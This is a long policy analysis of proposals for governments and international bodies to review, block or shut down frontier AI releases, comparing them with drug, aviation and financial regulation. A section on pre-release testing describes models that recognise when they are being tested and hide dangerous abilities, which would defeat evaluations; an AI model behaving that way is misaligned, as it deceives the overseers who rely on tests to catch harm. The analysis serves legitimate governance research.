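3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional checks on this power. One would make the agency ask a court for any remedy. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It couldn't block a model its engineers thought was dangerous if a qualified evaluator with plenty of time had concluded that the model was safe. This would make it harder for politicians to punish a company they disliked, but it would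 effectively leave the decision to the private evaluator.

By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers an even narrower draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only a federal judge in Washington, DC, could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would bar all other departments and officials from suspending a model, so it would probably have ruled out an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

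"Imminent" is an awkward test for a decision about release. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may pose no imminent threat until somebody tries, which could be months after the developer has published its weights. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the bill was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other leading developers had, but was weaker than a rival bill in the House. OpenAI's proposal from earlier in June went less far, giving the evaluator no power to block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

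### A review agency with emergency powers

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) starts from the June shutdown and argues that the government needs both a competent evaluator and the legal authority to act on its findings. Without that authority, officials resort to laws meant for other purposes, and they issue orders based on unchecked claims if there is no competent evaluator.

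His agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported a serious and immediate threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency independently confirmed the threat and published a written decision within 30 days. The remedy would also have to fit the problem, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and some monitoring.

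Engineers at Rasser's agency would have had three days to reproduce the jailbreak in the Fable 5 complaint, and they could have ordered a fix without cutting off every customer. Three days might be too long in an emergency, so such an agency probably needs a way to restrict a hosted model for a few hours while it checks.

A clear statute would also be easier to defend in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order and invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Unlike a new law about AI releases, a licensing system based on an old export law is vulnerable to that argument.

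If courts treated releasing a model as speech, the procedure would matter even more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, go to court promptly and hold up the film only briefly in the meantime. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government, and Anthropic's draft bill leaves the decision to a judge, so both approaches are closer to this standard than the summer's secret reviews.

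### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required the leading developers to be audited twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

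Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place, but ten days later she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

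Reports conflict on whether the FRONTIER Act would let anyone stop a release. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the act gives the government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) relays the sponsors' summary, which lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments but does not mention a power to halt deployment. The power may be in the bill's enforcement provisions, or the revision may change it.

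The negotiators of a Senate draft wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care. But the draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to remain able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Anyone who defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people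 and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, so the bill might not have applied to it.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body on the FINRA model | The body, once review became mandatory | If the model failed its tests before release | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Imminent risk above the harm threshold | Shown to lawmakers |
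| Rasser's review agency | The agency, subject to the courts | After it had confirmed a threat | Proposal |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for up to 60 days | During and after its review | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft | The federal government | If a model was unsafe | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Unclear | Revised text awaited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After an incident | In committee |
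| California report | State officials, subject to the courts | Imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Recommendation |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. One of their likely priorities is a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the committee that handles technology. It calls for independent auditors to check that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing the models it covers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But President Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)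 describes openings for bipartisan laws on frontier models but says their scope and timing are uncertain.

### California's emergency order

California may act first. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released a state report recommending mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts this with federal policy, which he says allows "the fox to guard the henhouse".

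Of the measures described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an emergency shutdown order responds most directly to a dangerous release. State officials could issue one if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed.

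*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes a process in which the developer would have to act first and the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the problem. To make that possible, developers would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers and have independent experts test them regularly. They would also have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. According to the article, the report it covers acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

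This power would let California recall a system but not refuse permission for its launch. The legislature would still have to pass the proposal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work on turning the recommendations into law.

### What makes approval work for drugs

Several people have compared AI licensing to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must run first.

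The method suits drugs because a drug is a fixed molecule that a patient takes at a stated dose for a stated disease. A company tries the drug on a few people, then on hundreds or thousands, comparing them with similar patients who don't get it. The trial shows how often the drug helps and how often it causes side effects. The company pays for this expensive evidence because it can't sell the drug without that evidence.

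Carpenter and Ezell identify four ways in which frontier AI fits badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, and customers can connect it to new tools.
- **Nobody knows the probabilities.** A trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver, but no trial can measure how often a model will contribute to a pandemic.
- **The risks can spread.** A cyberattack can hit people who have never used the model.
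- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train the model, another may adapt it and a third may run it.

They conclude that simply copying the FDA would be a poor fit, and that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests. This doesn't rule out approval later. A law can deal with the first problem by defining which changes need a new review. Anthropic's framework similarly requires a new public report when a developer releases a materially more capable model or materially weakens the safeguards on a comparable one. The second problem has eased for hacking, which testers can measure on realistic networks, but not for loss of control.

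Even drug regulators approve some drugs that don't work and reject some that do. Under its usual statistical standard, the FDA accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Researchers typically enroll enough patients to keep the chance of missing a drug that works at 10% to 20%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked whether the 2.5% standard strikes the right balance, given how much each mistake harms patients.

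They found that the best limit depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, it was 23.9%, so the FDA's standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2%, so the standard was too lax. An AI agency would have the same problem if it used one standard for every system. It should accept more uncertainty about a hosted model for medical research than about open weights with the same biological knowledge.

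The FDA's record shows both errors. A 2014 study led by Leonard Sacks looked at 302 applications for new drugs. The FDA approved half of them the first time and eventually approved 71 more, after a median delay of 435 days. Not all of these delays were mistakes, because some gave companies time to fix a real problem, such as the wrong dose. In the other direction, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them later had a significant safety problem, although the companies withdrew only three.

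### What Boeing's certification missed

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. These employees know the design better than any outsider, but their employer wants to sell the aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, responded to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change. Approval of the first version therefore gave little assurance that the version that flew was safe.

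A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. If regulators had required simulator training for pilots, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. These employees had legal authority and the right expertise, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

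The government's recall decision was arguably worse. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. China grounded the aircraft the day after that crash, two days before the United States did.

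The 737 MAX case is a warning for any AI agency that relies on a developer's own tests. The agency should have to approve important changes, and evaluators inside a company need to report to someone the company can't promote or dismiss. But the case doesn't justify leaving safety to the manufacturer. Flying on a large airline is extremely safe, and the main failures happened where the FAA had too little information or didn't act on what it had.

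### What FINRA can and can't do

FINRA is a weaker model for an AI regulator than Hassabis's proposal suggests. It mostly supervises brokers' conduct and doesn't decide whether a new share is too dangerous to sell. A broker who breaks the rules usually costs clients money, which the broker or an insurer can often repay. FINRA can therefore learn from its mistakes in a way that a regulator dealing with catastrophes can't.

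The main advantage of an industry-funded body is money. FINRA, which is funded this way, spends more than $1 billion a year, over 100 times the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A similar body for AI could pay engineers closer to what developers offer and buy enough computing power to test the largest models.

However, a private body's power to block a product is legally uncertain. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker under an expedited procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would likely need similar government review. The government would then have to build a capable supervisor as well, which removes some of the appeal of using a private body.

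Government supervision does not guarantee that anyone will catch a fraud either. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's decades-long Ponzi scheme despite repeated and detailed warnings. The brokers' self-regulatory system, in which he was a prominent figure, also missed it.

### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, such as to keep out competitors. AI regulation is clearly at risk of capture, since the leading developers have written several of the designs for their own regulator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

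Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, since in June the government acted on a private company's report that no trusted public body had checked. An agency that published its findings would at least make it easier to see who had influenced a decision. He also wants the agency's leaders to have fixed terms and its budget to be protected by law. Fixed terms may help less than he hopes, because in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two dismissed members of independent agencies out of office while they challenged their removal.

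The way evaluators get paid is easier to fix, and there is good experimental evidence on it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

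Anthropic's June framework includes most of these ideas. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund pay them. The October draft bill, as CNA describes it, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to write a favourable report. Congress should prefer the June version, given the Gujarat evidence.

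### Small developers and long queues

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. He warned that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which he said wouldn't adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Fortune responded that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

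The queue's length depends mostly on how many models need review. If five developers each released six frontier models a year and every review took 30 days, three review teams could handle them all. If every update counted as a new model and there were 300 reviews a year, the agency would need about 25 teams. Defining a major change narrowly would therefore do more to prevent queues than shortening the deadline.

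Sacks is partly wrong about China. It already requires approval for AI services offered to the public, although its developers don't face the kind of test for catastrophic risks that Amodei wants. Sacks's point about competition is stronger for models that people can download. An American agency could stop companies from offering an unapproved Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't stop someone in another country from using it.

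A review takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, because much of its cost is the same whatever the size of the developer. A review that costs $10 million adds 1% to a $1 billion training budget but 20% to a $50 million one. All the main proposals therefore exempt smaller developers, but they use different thresholds. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt a small company even if it found a cheap way to build a dangerous model and published the weights. Hassabis's threshold depends on what the model can do, so it would cover that company. An agency could use his threshold and pay for small developers' reviews from the industry fund.

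### Tests that don't predict harm

The most serious doubt about an approval process is whether its tests work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, warns that test results before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It also notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

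An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are dangerous, so the chance that a released model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%. That is a large improvement, but still above the 1% limit in the earlier example of a catastrophic release.

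If dangerous models could detect that they were being tested, and the test caught only 20% of them, 40 of the 895 models that passed would be dangerous. That is about 4.5%, barely lower than with no test. Approval might even do harm if hospitals and banks took it as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions. An agency would therefore need to keep measuring how often its tests miss dangerous models, for example by secretly including models that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous ability.

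About 70% of the flagged models in the first calculation are safe, so a failed test should usually lead to a closer examination or a limited release instead of a permanent ban. Some dangerous models will always pass, so the agency has to keep monitoring models after approval, as drug regulators do. If it spent its whole budget on the 30 days before release, it would have nobody left to notice that an approved model had started causing harm.

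## Which international bodies have been proposed, and what could they approve or block?

Even a good national agency would leave its citizens exposed to models released abroad. An American regulator might block a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and a developer in another country might then publish the weights of a similar one. Proposals for an international body try to address this problem. In a few, member countries would decide together whether a developer may build or release a model. In most, each country would still make that decision itself, and the body would set standards, check how well countries applied them or share information.

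Both approaches can weaken the unilateralist's curse, but a joint vote can do so far more. Suppose the seven parties in the earlier example, who each misjudge a harmful system 10% of the time, are national regulators. If better tests and training halved their error rate, the chance that a harmful system is released would fall from 52% to about 30%. A joint majority vote would cut it to 0.27% even at the original error rate, but only if a refusal binds all seven countries, which is much more than most governments have offered.

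### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would work in five steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator applies them to developers.
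3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws and regulator meet the standards.
4. If they do, it certifies the state. If they later fall short, it can withdraw the certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

A country might attract AI developers by barely regulating them, and a local carmaker might use one of their models to design brakes. Certified countries would then refuse the cars, even if nobody had found a fault in the brakes. This would give the carmaker a good reason to lobby its government for proper AI regulation.

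The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A certified country that kept buying the cars would risk losing its certificate. Each new member would make staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, because they would lose another market.

Aviation already works partly like this. The FAA assesses whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico based on its assessment of the country's regulator, not the safety of any particular aircraft. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

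Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being on its "grey list" reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A poor rating can therefore do serious harm, but money is easier to trace than the use of AI in a supply chain.

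Trager and colleagues don't settle how many seats or votes each country would have, and the bodies they use as models make decisions differently. ICAO's council of 36 states can adopt a standard with 24 votes. Under that rule, an AI body could adopt a standard that the United States opposed. The Financial Action Task Force works by consensus, which would let the United States block any standard it expected not to meet.

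The organisation would have no vote on individual releases. If a certified country's regulator approved a dangerous model, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, but the weights might already be public by then. Import bans are also poorly suited to open weights, because customs officers have no goods to stop when a developer gives its model away, and a factory can use the model without telling anyone.

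The organisation could address this by putting the decision rule into its standards. For example, it could certify only countries that require approval before any open-weight release above a certain level of capability. National regulators would still make the decisions, but none could let a developer publish such a model without examining it first. This would help with the most careless countries, but not if a careful regulator made a mistake or if a government released a military model, since the proposal covers only civilian AI.

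### Inspecting developers

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI projects. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model.

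Restricting deployment goes well beyond what the International Atomic Energy Agency can do. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors. In September 2026, OpenAI decided for itself whether and to whom to release GPT-6 Astra. An AI authority with the power to restrict deployment could have told it to give the model only to vetted security testers, or not to release it at all.

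The proposal has no list of members, no voting rule and no penalty for a country that refused inspectors. A board dominated by the countries with the leading developers might rarely restrict anything. If every member had one vote, countries with no frontier developers could decide what American and Chinese companies released.

Altman and his colleagues were clearer about what the authority should not regulate. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and let each country decide what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without this kind of regulation. Before the authority was set up, developers would voluntarily adopt some of its likely requirements, and individual countries would then make them law. By December 2026 the leading American developers had partly completed the first step through the White House Accord, but Congress had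 not completed the second.

### The call of 21 September 2026

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched the most prominent government initiative so far at the United Nations. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre also compared the institution he wanted to the IAEA. But the leaders agreed to something much weaker than OpenAI's 2023 proposal.

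*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the call's full text and lists its 22 signatories. They come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day, possibly because another country had joined or because Finland was counted twice.

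France is not on the Finnish president's list, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) confirmed a few days later that it hadn't signed yet, nor had the United States, China, Britain or India. ChannelNews suggested that some of these countries might agree with the idea but prefer to lead their own initiative, as France did in November.

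The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

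Such an institution would not license releases. It might not inspect anything itself either, since a body can "enable" verification by approving methods for national inspectors to use. The signatories don't specify who would make testing mandatory, or whether a developer whose model failed would have to hold it back. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The text also doesn't cover membership, votes or penalties.

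The power to convene states could still be useful if they met before the model was released. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. If the institution had existed and used the same threshold, its members might not have agreed on a meeting date before customers had the model. The rules would need to require developers to warn the institution as soon as early tests suggested that a model might cross a threshold, and to wait for the meeting before releasing it.

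The modest wording probably made it easier to collect signatures. Støre said that Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, agreed by text message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek version of a *Wall Street Journal* story. Leaders who agree that quickly to explore an institution could hardly agree as quickly to let foreign governments block a product from one of their own companies, although few of the signatories have a leading developer.

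Singapore is one of two signatory governments that have given a little more detail. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that countries should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). He also thought the world might need an institution to set technical standards for AI, as existing bodies do in other fields.

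In a framework convention, countries accept general duties first and negotiate specific limits later. For example, countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first binding targets for cutting emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, didn't take effect until 2005. Its members have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. Countries negotiating an AI convention could set a faster timetable and agree on voting rules at the start. If they copied the climate convention too closely, a single determined country could delay a limit on releases for years.

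Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards for banks, but its members have to put the standards into their own law. If Carney's AI body worked the same way, it could recommend that countries forbid a type of release, but each country would decide whether to do so.

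### The Paris Call

France presented its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. Its signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and widely available. According to Al Bayan, they were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the September call. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the signatories.

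The main novelty is that developers signed alongside governments. The developers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Under the agreement, as described in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers will publish the known risks and limits of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and make sure they can be shut down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

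All the signatories will also work on a common framework for evaluating models. It would cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They plan to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public database. This could help countries that can't afford their own testing centre. For example, a regulator in Nairobi could look up a model's British test results before letting a hospital use it.

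The Paris Call's signatories agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation but haven't created one. The call gives nobody the power to block a release. The French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews noted, so a developer that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which sounds more like coordination than joint decision-making.

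Britain wants to develop AI safety standards through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it also works by consensus, and its agreements aren't legally binding, so it is better suited to negotiating common tests than to deciding whether a system is released.

### One place to build the most advanced AI

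*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. Member states would ban such development everywhere else, fund the consortium together and share the benefits. Companies could continue to build narrow AI, such as a program that only reads X-rays.

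The consortium would decide whether to train a new model, whether to use it internally and whether to give outsiders access, all of which developers now decide on their own. Suppose its scientists built a model that was very good at designing both medicines and pathogens. The members could keep the model inside a secure site, let medical researchers submit questions and send out only the answers that had passed a check. As long as the ban held, no competitor could pressure them to release the model by releasing a similar one first.

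This removes two of the problems with separate developers. The most optimistic developer can no longer decide for everyone, because a single decision covers the whole world. And in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a single team has no reason to cut corners, because it has no competitors.

However, the same institution would build the models and judge whether they were safe. Its scientists might want to see a model used after spending years on it, and the governments funding the consortium would want medicines and economic growth. The members would need safety reviewers who answered to somebody other than the consortium's management. Otherwise the consortium would have the same conflict of interest that OpenAI and Anthropic have now, with no rival laboratory to notice its mistakes. A model kept inside the consortium could still do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

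The paper does not work out the voting rule. If every member had to approve a release, one government could keep a cancer treatment from the rest of the world, but under a simple majority a country could help pay for a model and then have to live with a release it considered reckless. The members might sensibly use different rules for different decisions, such as a simple majority for giving hospitals access to a hosted model and a large majority for publishing weights.

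Hausenloy and colleagues also say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. A company that kept training would presumably be punished under its own country's law. They leave it to others to work out how to treat a country that stayed out, or joined and cheated. This is a large gap, because the consortium loses most of its advantages if one capable developer remains outside it.

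### A ban that the members could lift

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other countries, that would stop the development of more powerful AI.

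The agreement would mainly limit training. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. These limits would have prevented anyone from training the frontier models of 2026. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would begin to apply, and about a twentieth of the computing power that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

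To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips. Countries would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, but five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would find it hard to train a prohibited model.

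The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Without this ban, developers could keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. If their methods became ten times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that once needed 10²⁵. The coalition would then have to lower its limit to keep the same level of safety.

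The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development can go ahead without a risk of extinction, international instability or catastrophic misuse. An inspector couldn't use that goal as a test. To allow larger training runs, the parties would have to revise the agreement. Since the coalition depends on the United States and China, the other members could hardly outvote either of them on this.

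The ban would continue until both countries agreed that the danger had passed. Today, by contrast, developers go ahead unless someone stops them. But either country could wreck the ban by abandoning the agreement and starting to train again, since the other would probably follow.

The draft is unusually explicit about what happens to countries that ignore it, including those that never joined. The coalition could start with sanctions and, in an extreme case, disable a country's computing facilities. This makes the draft the most forceful of the proposals, and the one under which a mistake by inspectors would be most dangerous.

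The coalition would decide who may train a model, but would have much less control over releases. A developer could stay below the limit and still produce a harmful model, such as a small one trained mostly on dangerous biological data. Countries would probably still want their own rules for releasing such models.

### China's organisation, Altman's forum and the United Nations

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to cooperate on innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and bring national rules closer together, none of which requires the power to stop a release. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), dates the organisation's founding to 29 July 2026, so it now exists at least formally.

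The voting rule is unclear, but China has shown some preference for consensus. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that countries should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework", The Irish Times reported. An organisation that worked by consensus could still help a country that wanted cheap models and training for its engineers. But if China objected, the organisation could do little about a Chinese developer that published dangerous weights.

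Altman made his latest proposal to the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, on 17 June 2026. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he called for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. He didn't say in the quoted remarks who would belong or whether the United States would lead it. A forum that began with the G7 would leave out China, at least at first, and the United States would be by far its strongest member in AI.

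This body would be much weaker than the one Altman and his colleagues proposed in 2023. It would test and advise, but it couldn't restrict deployment. Perhaps he thought a forum was more realistic. OpenAI also has more to lose from a strict authority now that it sells far more powerful models. He did tell the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reporter.gr. No forum based on his plan is known to have started work by December 2026, although OpenAI signed the Paris Call.

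In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote and none has a veto, created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two may have the same nationality. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026.

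The panel assesses research on AI and publishes an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. In September it released a shorter brief on safety and the loss of human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged experts from frontier developers to work with the panel. The panel needs their help because it cannot demand a model or a test result. It could tell governments how reliable a type of test is, but not whether OpenAI should release Astra.

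The Global Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments, companies and others discuss AI policy. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants don't vote on rules. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, and a country can ignore the summary without penalty. Guterres has endorsed the September call for a stronger institution, so the UN's leadership evidently doesn't think these two bodies are enough.

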